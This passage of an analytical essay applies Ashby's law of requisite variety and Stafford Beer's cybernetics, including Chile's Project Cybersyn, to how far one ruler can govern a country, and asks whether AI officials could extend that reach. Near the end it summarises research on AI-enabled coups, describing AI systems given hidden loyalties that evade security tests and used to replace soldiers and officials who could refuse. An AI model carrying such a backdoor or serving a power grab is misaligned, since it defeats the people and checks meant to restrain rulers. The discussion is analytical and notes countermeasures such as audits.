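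Another ruler wants to run the economy and keep the prices of 10,000 goods at the right level in every town. Each price can be too low, right or too high, which is about 1.58 bits. The total is about 15.8 million bits a day, and the ruler would need 37 days to get through one day's prices. These numbers are also invented. Both rulers govern the same people in the same towns, but the second faces nearly 16,000 times as much variety as the first.

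Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, makes the same point with a thermostat. Its dial may run from 0 to 100 degrees Celsius, but the thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, so the only relevant states are "too cold" and "warm enough". Redrawing the dial in Fahrenheit would add marks without adding variety.

Preventing a revolt takes more work than the first ruler's seven minutes a day. Somebody must walk around each town, listen to people in the market and decide whether "restless" is the right word before the town's condition can be reported as one bit. Berrisford notes that the Bank of England might appear to be interested in only two variables, the interest rate and the money supply, yet it surely gathers a lot of data to measure them and decide what to do. A modest goal reduces what the ruler personally has to handle, but a large organisation may still be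 needed to produce those few bits.

It is also not obvious in advance which distinctions matter for the goal. A ruler who ignores a quarrel over market fees because it seems unrelated to revolt may later find that the two were connected.

### Ashby's three ways out

Ashby thought that the variety of disturbances, rather than size in itself, makes a system hard to regulate. Large systems usually have more parts, and each part that can be in an unknown state, or that is open to outside influences, adds to this variety. A regulator's channel capacity limits how much of this variety it can counter, however its internal parts are arranged.

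The regulator can still decide where to use its capacity. In Ashby's examples, an ecologist may choose to control virus infections and leave the bacterial ones alone, and an economist may have to pick which aspect of an economy to work on. He compared this to a change in statistics. Statisticians used to assume that a cleverer colleague could always get more out of the same data, until Ronald Fisher showed that there was a maximum. After that, their job was to get close to it. A ruler also has to use limited capacity well, since time spent on the army is not available for the harvest.

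Ashby listed three ways in which a small regulator might cope with a very large system. (He added that often it simply can't, and the organism dies.)

One option is to accept lower standards. Ashby called this "somewhat trivial", though he told his readers not to forget it. If a ruler who wants to fix 10,000 prices settles for those of ten staple foods, the daily total falls from 15.8 million bits to about 15,800, or 26 minutes of work. The ruler then no longer controls the price of shoes, for example, which may not be trivial if the ruler has promised people shoes.

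Another is to enlarge the regulator, with more people or with machines. In principle the ruler could also try to increase his own capacity with a brain implant. Elon Musk has described the purpose of his implant company, Neuralink, as creating a high-bandwidth link between brains and AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through it at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him as well. Jiang is a little more cautious, because implants could reduce errors and bypass slow muscles, and the existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't exclude a faster stream of thoughts inside. But Jiang expects diminishing returns, because the person still has to form and confirm each choice. Nobody has yet shown that an implant can make a healthy person decide faster by anything like the factor of 116 in the example.

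The method that interested Ashby most was finding constraints, which make the real variety of the disturbances smaller than it looks. He wrote that discovering a constraint is a regulator's "only hope" if its capacity is fixed and the other methods are not available. The 50 million matters in the example came to 50 million bits only because each person's answer was assumed to be independent of everyone else's. If the matter is instead whether the water is running, and each town has a single supply, then everyone in a town has the same answer and the total falls to 1,000 bits, one for each town.

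Repetition is the constraint Ashby examined most closely. A cough is useful because it removes dust particles repeatedly over a lifetime, and a lifeboat goes out to one wreck after another. He found it hard to think of a regulator that acts only once. His best example was an observatory planning for a supernova, which its director is unlikely to see twice. The director has to work through the possibilities beforehand, such as where in the sky it might appear and whether it will be day or night.

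Much of government is repetitive in this way. A ruler who faces the same flood every spring can work out the response once and leave a standing order, which uses none of his capacity the next year. A coup is more like the supernova, because it may come only once, in a form nobody has seen before, and he may not get a second chance to learn from it.

A ruler can rely on a constraint only while it lasts. If all the country's wheat arrives through one port, bread prices in every town move together, and the ruler only needs to watch the port. Once merchants start using a second port, prices can move separately, and a ruler still watching only the first will miss changes that come through the second. Some rulers also try to impose constraints by forbidding people to do things that would need a response.

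Ashby also pointed out in 1958 that people can control something without understanding it. This helps a ruler with limited capacity, because explanations take up a lot of time. Suppose that in every year when the state released grain in March, there were no riots in June. The ruler can keep releasing grain in March without knowing whether it works by feeding people, by stopping merchants from hoarding or by showing that the government is paying attention. But the rule may stop working when conditions change, and a ruler who never knew why it worked will have trouble telling that it has failed before riots start in June.

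### Whether anyone can measure a state's variety

All the totals so far rest on invented numbers, and Berrisford doubts that anyone could replace them with real ones. If a government records whether each citizen is rich or poor, and communist or capitalist, a country with one citizen has four possible states. Berrisford argues that the variety of a country with a million citizens is unclear, because Ashby's measure makes no allowance for a population of similar individuals. A large business is even harder to measure, since it may track thousands of kinds of variable, making its variety "incalculable, and well-nigh infinite".

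Each of the million citizens has four possible states, or 2 bits, so together they have 2 million bits if they vary independently. If the government cares only whether someone is a rich communist, as in Berrisford's example, each citizen has two relevant states and the total is at most 1 million bits, or much less if rich communists are rare.

But Berrisford's second point is harder to answer. The list of things one might record about a citizen has no natural end, so a state has a definite variety only for a particular goal. Somebody has to work out which distinctions matter for that goal, how likely each possibility is and which possibilities tend to occur together, and nobody has done this for a whole country.

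Berrisford adds that Ashby's law fits best where one regulator is coupled to one system, whereas in society several controllers usually act on the same thing. Parents and teachers both regulate a child, for example, and sometimes want different results. Having several controllers could make the ruler's task harder or easier. Foreign buyers who push up the price of bread add a disturbance, while merchants who bring in grain whenever it gets expensive do some of the regulating for the ruler. A count of everything that can go wrong in a country therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, what the ruler has to deal with.

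The size of existing governments can't easily serve as a measure of the disturbances a state faces. As with Ashby's ship, a ministry of 10,000 people that keeps the price of bread steady gives only an upper limit on the disturbances, since some of the staff may have very little to do. Premise 2 needs a lower limit. Cutting the staff by half and seeing whether the price begins to swing would be more informative, although the price might swing only because the wrong people were cut.

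We can use the law to identify which changes make a ruler's task harder, even if nobody can say how many bits of capacity the task requires. If a ruler narrows the set of acceptable outcomes, any collection of responses that meets the new goal would also have met the old one. The ruler therefore needs at least as much capacity as before, and usually more. But this only compares goals within one country, and it can't settle whether a given ruler has enough capacity.

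For some goals, counting the ruler's hours is enough to test premise 2. A ruler who wants every verdict in the country to follow from the evidence, and who needs six hours to hear a case, can hear two cases a day. Any sizeable country has more trials than that, so premise 2 is true for this goal, and no plausible estimate of human channel capacity would change that. If the ruler cares only about the verdicts in a handful of political trials each year, one person has plenty of time to decide them, and the premise is false for that goal.

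## Stafford Beer's amplifiers and attenuators in government

In Stafford Beer's theory, a ruler who cannot match the variety of a whole country can use two kinds of device. An *amplifier* is anything that increases the variety of responses made on a regulator's behalf, and an *attenuator* is anything that reduces the variety a regulator has to deal with.

In *Designing Freedom*, a series of Canadian radio lectures from 1973, Beer explained amplifiers and attenuators with the example of a department store. Customers want many different things, and the store could match their variety by giving each of them a personal salesman, but no store can afford that. Instead, it divides itself into departments. Customers sort themselves by going to shoes or kitchenware, and a fairly small staff can serve them all because each clerk needs to know only one kind of goods. The departments amplify the staff's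 variety. The store could also attenuate the customers' variety by stocking shoes in a single size, which would leave the shoe clerk with almost nothing to decide.

Suppose that a shop's customers ask for 256 different things (8 bits), that each request needs its own response, and that one clerk can learn to handle 16 of them (4 bits). Sixteen departments with a clerk in each can handle all 256. Cutting the stock to 16 items also closes the gap of 4 bits, and costs much less. Both solutions satisfy Ashby's law, but the second leaves 240 of the 256 requests unmet. Those customers can go to another shop, but a citizen whose problem has no box on the government's form usually has nowhere else to go, and the problem remains unsolved.

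An attenuator is therefore safe for a ruler only if what it removes does not threaten his goals, or if somebody else is handling it.

### Relaxation time

A response can be correct and still come too late. Beer used the term *relaxation time* for the time a system needs to settle after a shock, and argued that it must be shorter than the interval between shocks.

A ministry could have all the responses it needs and still fail because it acts too slowly. Suppose it needs ten weeks to restore the bread supply after a grain shipment fails to arrive: three to hear about the failure, four to decide what to do and three to move grain from the reserve. If a shipment fails once a year, the supply is normal for most of the year, but if one fails every eight weeks, the next failure always comes before the ministry has dealt with the last, and the supply never returns to normal. The reserve grain may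 even make things worse if it reaches a town that has recovered while another is running out.

Beer suspected that many modern institutions were in this position. In *Brain of the Firm* (first published in 1972), he suggested that organisations might now take longer to carry out their decisions than the average interval between new technologies. A ruler has little control over how often shocks arrive, so he mostly has to shorten the ten weeks.

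### Four attenuators in government

No minister can read everything, so every government attenuates the information that reaches its ministers. Beer identified four ways governments do this, often without anyone asking whether the lost information was important.

One attenuator is to divide the country among departments, each with its own model of its share. When a problem belongs to two departments, each sees only part of it. A damp block of flats might show up as repair bills in the housing ministry and as bronchitis in the health ministry, with nobody in a position to connect the two. Departments work better in a shop, because shoes and saucepans have little to do with each other.

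Governments also rely on static models of industries, such as a table of steelworks and their capacities. The table can be perfectly accurate and still be no help to a minister who wants to know whether a drop in steel output this month will stop the car plants next month.

The third is aggregation. If one mill produces 50% of its usual output and another produces 150%, their average is normal. The minister sees no problem, although one mill may have a broken machine and the other may be wearing its machines out.

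The fourth is delay. By the time a quarterly report reaches the minister, some of the problems it describes have ended and new ones have begun, so he may respond to conditions that no longer exist. Delay also adds to the relaxation time, since nobody can start to correct a problem before hearing of it.

Beer thought that computers could have helped with all this, but that governments used them to produce more data internally when they needed to absorb the variety coming from the outside world. An official who used to receive a table of 20 figures might now get a printout of 2,000, which takes much longer to read but doesn't give the official any more ways to respond.

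Beer's remedy was to filter by exception. A computer compares each new figure with a forecast based on earlier ones, and passes on only the figures that differ enough to matter. Suppose 1,000 factories each send ten figures a day, and 1 per cent of the figures are abnormal. The filter reduces the 10,000 figures someone would have to read to about 100. Learning which ones they are takes about 800 bits, or less than a minute and a half at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human beings. The filter also catches both mills that the average concealed, because it examines every figure before discarding any.

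But someone has to decide what the filter treats as normal. The filter also can't report on anything that nobody measures. If the factories report their output but not their accidents, an official who hears nothing about accidents can't conclude that there were none.

A government could use a computer model of the public to respond to people's needs, but Beer also warned that a despotic government could misuse the same model.

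### What is left for the top

If a filter holds back 9,900 figures, the ruler relies on someone else to manage whatever those figures describe. Beer's *viable system model* is a theory of how to organise this delegation. A viable system is one capable of independent existence. Beer held that every such system has the same five subsystems, which he first worked out from the human nervous system.

The model's division of work is the part that matters to a ruler. *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?* (Thomas, 2006) explains that one of the model's five subsystems consists of the units that carry out the organisation's activities. Each unit is itself a viable system with units of its own. The other four subsystems hold the units together, and Beer wanted them to intervene only as much as that requires. The units therefore absorb most of the variety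 where it arises, and the top handles the rest.

A small drop in the share of problems settled at lower levels can greatly increase the ruler's workload. Suppose a million problems arise in a country every day. If factories and towns settle 99 per cent of them, and regional offices settle 99 per cent of the remainder, only 100 reach the ruler. If each level settles 95 per cent instead, the regional offices receive 50,000 problems and pass on 2,500, which gives the ruler 25 times as many to handle.

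This means that a ruler who takes decisions away from the units has more problems to deal with. If factory managers have to ask the capital before they replace a broken pump, they settle fewer problems themselves and send the rest to the capital. The model therefore supports premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that most of the regulation must come from somewhere other than the ruler. Beer expected people to supply it, although the arithmetic would be the same if machines did.

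A crisis tends to pull decisions towards the top. Beer observed that when a group is under stress, its members refer more and more to one dominant person, and one person, not always the dominant one, starts to control outsiders' access to the group. He considered this acceptable while the stress lasted, because the person in charge usually has the contacts needed to relieve it. But this person may get used to being The Boss and keep acting as one after the crisis is over.

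Beer also worried that the subsystems meant to serve the units could begin to work for their own survival instead. He believed this had happened in every government he had studied. A ruler who builds a large staff to coordinate the country may find that the staff spends much of its effort preserving itself.

### Project Cybersyn

Beer had an opportunity to apply these ideas to a national economy in Chile. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, Salvador Allende's government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries by the end of 1971, and it needed a way to manage them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post in the state development corporation, Corfo, wrote to Beer for advice in July 1971, and Beer arrived that November.

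Chile's national computer centre owned four mainframes and could spare time on only one. Beer connected that computer to a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and other links. The previous government had bought 400 of these machines and left them in storage. Ideally, enterprises would send in their figures every day, instead of long printed reports that drew on monthly or yearly data. The daily figures were an attempt to remove two of Beer's four attenuators, aggregation and delay.

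A program called Cyberstride was to do the filtering. It used a statistical method that revised its forecast with each new figure, and it was meant to identify whether a change was the start of a trend, a lasting jump or a blip. Specialists first had to study every nationalised enterprise, choose which figures to track and set an acceptable range for each, which was a target set in Ashby's sense.

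Beer favoured indicators that compared three quantities, and he later suggested using them for food as well as industry. Suppose a neighbourhood has 60 kilos of meat, could have 80 if the region's supplies were divided fairly, and would like 100. The gap between 60 and 80 is a problem for whoever distributes meat, and the gap between 80 and 100 is a problem for whoever decides how much to import. The comparison is a good attenuator because it discards nearly everything about the neighbourhood but keeps the distinctions people need to see who should act.

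In Beer's design, when the program found a problem, it would warn the enterprise first and give the people there some time to deal with it before anyone above them became involved. This put the viable system model into practice. The designers meant it to protect each enterprise's autonomy as well as to reduce the centre's work.

The plan also included an economic simulator called CHECO, which would let the government try out long-term policies before adopting them. An operations room in Santiago would bring the results together on wall screens for the people making decisions.

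### What worked and what nobody finished

*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011), a book-length history, shows that Chile never fully implemented the system. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a sceptical set of notes based on that book and the technical papers behind it, the statistician Cosma Shalizi ranks the system's four parts by usefulness, with the telex network first.

Cyberstride did eventually run, but collecting the figures, processing them on the mainframe and returning the results took so long that Shalizi considers it a complete failure at detecting problems early. Beer had blamed delay for blinding governments, and his own filter suffered from it too. The delay also gave factory managers little reason to interrupt their work to send in figures promptly, since the warnings would come too late to help them.

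CHECO's team produced some models, but Shalizi found no mention in Medina's book of any decision-maker consulting them. The screens in the operations room were not connected to a computer. They displayed slides, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand.

Beer spent 10 January 1973 in the summer heat of the control room, supervising changes to the simulator's screen. He wrote that the room now existed but was of course not "running the Chilean economy", and that only the linkages remained to be made. That left a great deal undone, because nobody can control anything from a control room until it is linked to what is happening outside.

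### The strike of October 1972

The telex network's real test came in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government used the network to keep essential goods moving along a country more than 5,000 kilometres long. Twenty telex machines ran at once in a command centre at Corfo, and Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Officials learned from the messages which roads were open, where the government's trucks were and which places most needed fuel or raw materials.

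The network worked as an amplifier. Officials could find out which roads were blocked and send each available truck where it would do the most good. The network also shortened the relaxation time, because officials in Santiago could learn of a shortage the same day. But one person couldn't have run it alone. Reading 2,000 messages at a minute each would take more than 33 hours, so the government needed a roomful of people in Santiago, and more people at the other end to report honestly and drive the trucks.

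Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike. Shalizi agrees that it bought time and a better bargaining position, but points out that the strike ended with a political compromise, in which Allende brought top generals into the cabinet. He also finds no sign that the officials who coordinated the trucks used Cyberstride, the operations room or any principle from cybernetics, and he thinks telegrams would have worked just as well.

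The last point is probably fair to Cybersyn's computing but a little unfair to Beer. His design included a fast channel between people who know about a problem and people who can solve it, though this was its least novel part. After the strike, the government extended the telex network to the ministries and the central bank, but did not extend the filter beyond industry. Beer drew a similar lesson from this himself, that instant communication brings great benefits quickly and the filtering can be fairly crude.

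Chile's experience may be of little use in judging what better filtering could do today. Cyberstride had to share one mainframe, but Shalizi notes that the same software would now run easily on a phone, so every factory manager could have a copy. He then asks why anyone would need to send the figures to the capital. The best answer he can suggest is that someone with figures from every factory might see how a problem in one industry will affect the others. That person would also need a good model of the economy, and good models are rare.

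The strike led Flores to believe that the system, though still useful, could not regulate problems on the scale of Chile's, including runaway inflation, falling copper prices, a lack of foreign credit, hoarding and the threat of violence. Officials could learn by telex within minutes that the price of copper had fallen, but they could not raise the world price. When the truckers struck again in August 1973, officials could again find out which trucks were available and which roads were open. But they could not stop people from attacking the trucks, and by mid-month 20 people had died.

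The government also lacked control over some of the country's most important amplifiers. Beer wanted to present Cybersyn to the whole nation, but the opposition dominated the press and broadcasting. He calculated that a government with about 40 per cent support needed to amplify its side two and a half times to reach everybody. This is a loose use of Ashby's law, because a share of the vote is not a measure of variety. Beer was right to worry, though, since an amplifier that someone else controls may not carry the ruler's message. On 7 January 1973, before the planned announcement, the British newspaper The Observer ran the story under the headline "Chile run by computer". Beer thought this set the tone for the coverage that followed.

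### Worker control or central control

Beer described Cybersyn as a way to decentralize power. He wanted workers to control the system, and recommended that they design the models of their own factories because he believed nobody knew a plant better than the people who worked there. He helped design operations-room controls that didn't require typing. He also planned a ten-day course to train 60 people at a time, in teams of five, who could then run their own courses. In an April 1973 paper, he called the workers the system's variety amplifiers. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) examines how the system's structure reflected the government's socialism.

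Critics thought any ruler could use Beer's model. After hearing Beer lecture in 1973, John Adams called it "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" that would work equally well for a slave and his owner. Patrick Rivett asked who would control the controller. Werner Ulrich argued in 1981 that Cybersyn would help workers become better tools of production without giving them any say in the purpose of their work, and that this was closer to "managerial fascism" than to democratic socialism. Chile's opposition feared a new form of government surveillance.

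The system the team built gives the critics some support. Trained engineers, rather than workers, decided what to measure in each factory, and Shalizi writes that ordinary workers were uninvolved. That may be a slight overstatement, because Beer reports that workers took part in a series of workshops at two large companies and quickly grasped the problems of production. But he estimated that spreading this approach to the whole economy would take ten years.

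The rule was that an enterprise should hear of its problem first, but in practice, when the staff noticed something wrong, they alerted the enterprise, the central telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. Medina writes, in a passage that Shalizi quotes, that removing this protection might have been as easy as walking down the hall. Nothing in the equipment enforced the rule, so an enterprise kept its autonomy only as long as the people in Santiago chose to leave it alone.

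Thomas defends Beer by distinguishing three things that affect a person's freedom: whether the person can overcome obstacles to a given choice, how wide the range of choices is, and who sets the limits of that range. He argues that Ulrich overlooks the range. Allende's coalition estimated that half of Chile's children under fifteen were malnourished, and higher production would have given their families choices they did not have. Thomas also treats the viable system model as value-free, so in his view nobody can blame it for how people use it.

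To determine who sets the limits, Thomas examines the government that used the model rather than the model itself. He applies the philosopher Karl Popper's test, which counts a state as politically free if a majority can change the government without bloodshed. Allende had sat in the Senate for 25 years and lost three presidential elections before winning in 1970, and Thomas finds no sign that he wanted to abolish the institutions that had defeated him. By this test, Allende's government was not hostile to freedom.

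That is a reasonable defence of Allende, but it doesn't apply to a ruler whom nobody can vote out. If the model is value-free, it doesn't protect the public from such a ruler, and Thomas's argument implies that the same telexes and filter should be judged differently if he used them. By April 1973, Beer had a similar worry. He judged that the project had met its technical aims and might still improve management, but would not bring the new system of government he had hoped for. He had also watched officials adopt the filter and the operations room while ignoring the organisational changes meant to accompany them. He wrote that the parts of his invention could become "instruments of oppression" if others took it apart and used them separately.

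The pieces would help a ruler watch his factories more than they would help him run them all himself. If he keeps the filter but takes away the factories' power to solve their own problems, he will hear about the broken pumps sooner, but he will need enough staff in the capital to decide what to do about each one.

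## How a limited controller can build a stronger one

In Beer's day, the staff who decided what to do about a broken pump had to be people. But Ashby had already argued, at the end of his 1956 book, that a controller of limited capacity can make a second controller with more capacity than its own. If this holds for AI, a ruler who thinks at 10 bits a second could still direct machinery that regulates a whole country. Ashby's argument is the best case against premise 4 of the sceptical argument, which is that AI cannot supply the missing variety while staying at the ruler's command.

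Ashby came to this idea by asking where regulators come from. To make a machine with the properties you want, you have to select it from all the machines you might have made instead. That selection is itself an act of regulation, so making a regulator requires another regulator. He thought this regress ended with natural selection, which has favoured regulators for as long as there has been life.

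Ashby then considered a group of sociologists, with ordinary human capacity, who want to regulate the social and economic world. He argued that they could build a regulator better at the job than they are, because a regulator's capacity sets no upper limit on the capacity of another regulator it builds.

### Choosing a rule once

Ashby's table game shows how a limited controller can build a stronger one without breaking the law of requisite variety. In the table with three rows and three columns, R wins every time by following one rule, which fixes a reply to each row. There are 27 such rules, because each row could get any of three replies. Picking the winning rule takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

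If D is equally likely to choose any row, playing by hand takes about 1.58 bits of selection a round. Specifying the rule for a machine takes about 4.75 bits in total, the same as three rounds by hand. After 1,000 rounds, the machine has done about 1,585 bits of selection without the designer having to select anything more.

The machine has to see D's choice in every round. The law requires 1.58 bits a round to reach whatever picks the reply, but these bits go straight from D to the machine and use none of the designer's capacity.

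Ashby's example was a water bath that needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, which is one bit, so a year's corrections come to 36,500 bits. He supposed that making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of design. In a year, the thermostat would therefore provide about 36 times as much selection as went into designing it.

The gain depends on how long the thermostat runs. At 100 corrections a day, it takes ten days to save as much work as its design took, so someone who needs the bath for only a week would do better to adjust it by hand. Ashby said that there might be no gain, and that a practical person compares the effort of building the machine with the effort of doing the job. A ruler can expect large gains from automating tax returns and pension claims, which arrive every day in much the same form, and much smaller gains from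 automating the response to a rare event such as a coup.

### Where the extra capacity comes from

A crane driver lifts tons by moving a lever. The driver's effort only moves the lever, while coal or electricity lifts the load. Ashby called this *supplementation*, meaning that the extra comes from another source, which the controller only directs. His simplest example of an amplifier was a boy whose father does the heavy lifting for him.

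Ashby thought the same was true of regulation. The law of requisite variety rules out directly magnifying a controller's capacity, much as the conservation of energy rules out a lever that creates power, but it allows that capacity to be supplemented. A crane's designer should remember that the crane doesn't amplify anything, though someone unloading a ship can forget this as long as there is plenty of cheap power.

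In one of Ashby's examples, a man's equipment suffers from fluctuations in the mains voltage, hundreds of them a second, far too many for him to correct. He solves the problem by ordering a mains stabiliser from a catalogue whose only other items are a television set and a frequency changer. His choice among the three supplied 1.58 bits, and he depended on the manufacturer for nearly all the rest. Ashby expected readers to object that this was hardly amplification, and replied that the man's dependence on the manufacturer is no more blatant than a crane driver's dependence on a power supply.

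Ashby's most useful example for a ruler is of twenty men who must keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may fail if each man works the controls of 100 rooms himself. But if they instead become mechanics who maintain air conditioners, keeping the machines in order may take less regulation than keeping the rooms in order, and then the twenty men can control all 2,000 rooms.

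Part of the supplementation here comes from whoever designed and built the machines, and part comes from the rooms. Each room's temperature reaches its own air-conditioner directly, so the mechanics never have to know it. This is the biggest difference between Ashby's arrangement and a system that summarizes reports, where someone still has to read the summaries. The mechanics don't read anything about a room unless its machine breaks down.

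Ashby also pointed out that the hierarchy can continue upwards. A doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level. This is true in a way, although nobody would complain to the doctor about the heat.

A mammal's genes cannot hold enough information to specify a good response to everything the animal will meet. Instead, they specify a brain that can learn. The environment then supplies much of the detail, so the adult regulates far better than it could on genetic instructions alone. Ashby's Homeostat used the same method on a tiny scale. One part of the machine acted on another until the second part was stable and could correct disturbances itself.

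He then asked whether people could use their present powers to make a regulator "of much more than human capacity" and use it against the ills of society. He thought intelligence might be amplified too, since solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. If a talking black box kept giving correct answers to difficult problems, he wrote, we could hardly deny that its behavior was equivalent to high intelligence. This was speculation in 1956, and he ended the book there because the subject was too advanced for an introduction.

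### Twenty thousand words of instructions

Suppose a ruler writes 20,000 words of standing instructions for AI officials. At 10 bits a word, that is 200,000 bits, or under six hours of the ruler's capacity. Ten bits a word is a high estimate, since the fast typist in Zheng and Meister's review produced about 5. The AI officials then settle a million cases a day, choosing one of 32 possible decisions in each, which is 5 bits per case. Over a year, their selections total 1.825 billion bits, more than 9,000 times what the ruler put in.

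These figures are invented, and the ratio is proportional to the number of cases. But there would still be a gain if the figures were far off. The officials select 5 million bits a day, so at a steady rate they take about an hour to select as many bits as the instructions contain. The ruler's 432,000 bits a day would cover less than a tenth of the cases.

The rest comes from the same kinds of source as in Ashby's examples. The facts come from the cases, as when a claimant tells the AI official that she has lost her job and the ruler never hears of it. The AI's developers supply its ability to follow instructions, as the manufacturer supplied the stabiliser. Instructions of 20,000 words cannot cover everything that a million claimants a day will bring up, and the training data supplies much of what is missing. If a fisherman claims for a boat that sank in harbour, and the ruler never mentioned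 boats, the AI can still reach a sensible decision from what people have written about insurance, fishing and earlier claims.

As a result, the more unusual a ruler's goals are, the more of his own capacity he has to use. If he wants an ordinary pensions office, run honestly, he can ask for one in a sentence, because plenty has been written about how such offices work. He is like the man with the mains supply, who could use a stabiliser because somebody already made them. But if he wants pensions to depend on how far he trusts each of 300 local clans, the training data doesn't help. He has to provide the 300 judgments himself and revise them when his opinions change.

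The ratio of 9,000 also counts every decision as useful, although officials who decided at random would regulate nothing. If the AI officials would have decided every claim the same way without the ruler's instructions, the country might be well run, but the ruler would be in the position of the mechanics' doctor. The ratio measures how much selection takes place for each bit of the ruler's effort. To find out how much of that selection is due to the ruler, you would have to change his instructions and see how many decisions changed.

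A human civil service would achieve the same gain if 10,000 officials followed the same 20,000 words and settled 100 cases each a day. But AI might change where the supplementation comes from.

### What AI has done with short instructions

The mathematics results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 are an extreme case of a little instruction leading to a lot of selection. They came from an internal model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from one prompt to one AI agent.

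*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives figures for measuring the leverage. The model attempted about 4,000 open problems, and OpenAI published results on 372. It fully solved 63 per cent of these and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Most of the results were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples. Each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and cost perhaps $100 to $1,000.

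Even a 1,000-word prompt would contain only about 10,000 bits, or 17 minutes of one person's capacity, yet the model returned results that specialists had failed to reach. An AI system that does this is doing more than condensing the information that reaches its user. This refutes one half of premise 4, that AI can only summarise.

The size of the gain is harder to determine. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so nobody outside the company can count the words that went into the rest. The mathematicians who first posed the problems also did some of the selecting, because finding a question that is precise and worth answering takes years of work in a field. Their work is part of the supplementation, like the manufacturer's.

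A government would also find it hard to copy OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI could leave out the problems on which the model made no progress, which were about nine in ten. A pensions office has to decide every claim, although almost any claim is easier than an open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians can also check answers by machine. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. A pensions office has no equivalent way to check that a widow has received the right pension. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others within days, and those errors did little harm to anyone, whereas an office that stopped 14 pensions by mistake would have done some harm before it noticed.

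Speeding up one step adds less to output when other steps stay slow, as in software development. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match either increase. At the upper figure, each release therefore took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

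Before anyone can use a program, somebody has to decide what to build, and the code has to be written, reviewed, tested and fixed. The slowest of these steps limits how quickly the program is ready. The same would apply to a ministry. If AI drafts three times as many plans for flood defences, but the same few engineers have to inspect each site, the country will get few extra defences. The ruler could hand the inspections to machines too, but that would require robots that can inspect a riverbank as well as a model that can write a plan.

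There is good evidence that a short instruction can set off a very large amount of competent selection, at least where the goal is exact and a machine can check the result. The evidence is weaker on how much of this selection affects the world outside the computer. A ruler should gain the most leverage in work that consists of reading a file and making a decision, which is a large part of what governments do.

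### Replacing the people who could refuse

In politics, the supplementation Ashby describes has come from other people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state. Until now, anyone who wanted to take power by force has needed many others to help, or at least not to resist. Soldiers had to obey the order to occupy the parliament, and officials had to keep the government running afterwards. If AI systems could do these jobs, the plotters could manage without those people.

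They describe three ways this might happen. A head of government or a military leader could replace personnel with AI systems that are loyal to the leader alone. The leaders of an AI project could give their systems a hidden loyalty that security tests would miss and that would appear only after an army had deployed the systems. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and attack computer networks until nobody could stop them.

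In Ashby's terms, soldiers and officials are amplifiers, but they can refuse to work. The same 20,000 words might produce the same million decisions a day from human officials or from AI, but the officials could read the words, find them monstrous and quit. The people who wrote the AI's training data can't withdraw their contribution, because it is already in the model. If the AI obeys, which is a large assumption, the ruler has the same capacity without the risk of refusal.

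A ruler needs developers to build the AI systems, and while he needs them, they can refuse or report what he is asking for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the strongest systems. These measures all rely on people who can still object, so they would be of little use once AI had replaced those people.

The argument holds only if AI can do nearly all of this work, including the physical part. A system that writes excellent orders can't occupy a parliament without soldiers or robots. Carrying out a coup is also easier than governing. The plotters need only a few outcomes for a few days, such as control of the capital and no counter-attack, while a ruler has to keep the water running for years. Someone with enough capacity to take power may therefore not have enough to do everything they want with it.

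### Bar-Yam's objection

Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems, argued in *Complexity rising* (2002) that a group under one person's control cannot behave in a more complex way than that person, no matter how much that person delegates. If this is right, Ashby's two-stage method should fail for a ruler, however good the second stage is.

Bar-Yam starts with an idealized hierarchy, in which people communicate only with those directly above and below them. Suppose two provinces share a river, and the downstream province floods when the upstream one opens its dam. The two governors cannot talk to each other, so their common superior has to coordinate them, taking account of every effect that one province has on the other. At the top of the hierarchy, one person has to do the same for the country's largest parts, so the country's coordinated behavior can be no more complex than what that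 person can handle.

Such a hierarchy still makes the person at the top much more powerful. When a general orders an advance, 50,000 soldiers advance. In Bar-Yam's terms, a hierarchy amplifies the scale of one person's behavior but not its complexity. The legions of ancient Rome could have a huge effect because most soldiers did the same few things.

His best example of something too complex for one controller is a city's food. Thousands of restaurants and shops each want different goods at different times, from suppliers with their own stocks, lorries and cold stores. No single person could direct all this. Bar-Yam thought that central planners could cope only by allowing a few products in a few shops, which is what shoppers found under communist governments. (In Beer's terms, the planners attenuated the shoppers.)

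He also cited the end of dictatorships in Central and South America, the break-up of the Soviet bloc and the decline of top-heavy corporations as evidence. These events fit his theory, but they also fit many others, and he did not measure the complexity of any of the governments that fell.

The objection would also apply to a computer that only passed information to the ruler and orders back. More than twenty years ago, Bar-Yam briefly considered having a program allocate a country's oil supply, and thought that the difficulty of the calculation and of getting the data in and out would often rule this out. AI systems can now read an invoice or answer a shopkeeper's message, which solves much of the data problem, although they still can't read information that nobody recorded.

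### Rooms that share a boiler

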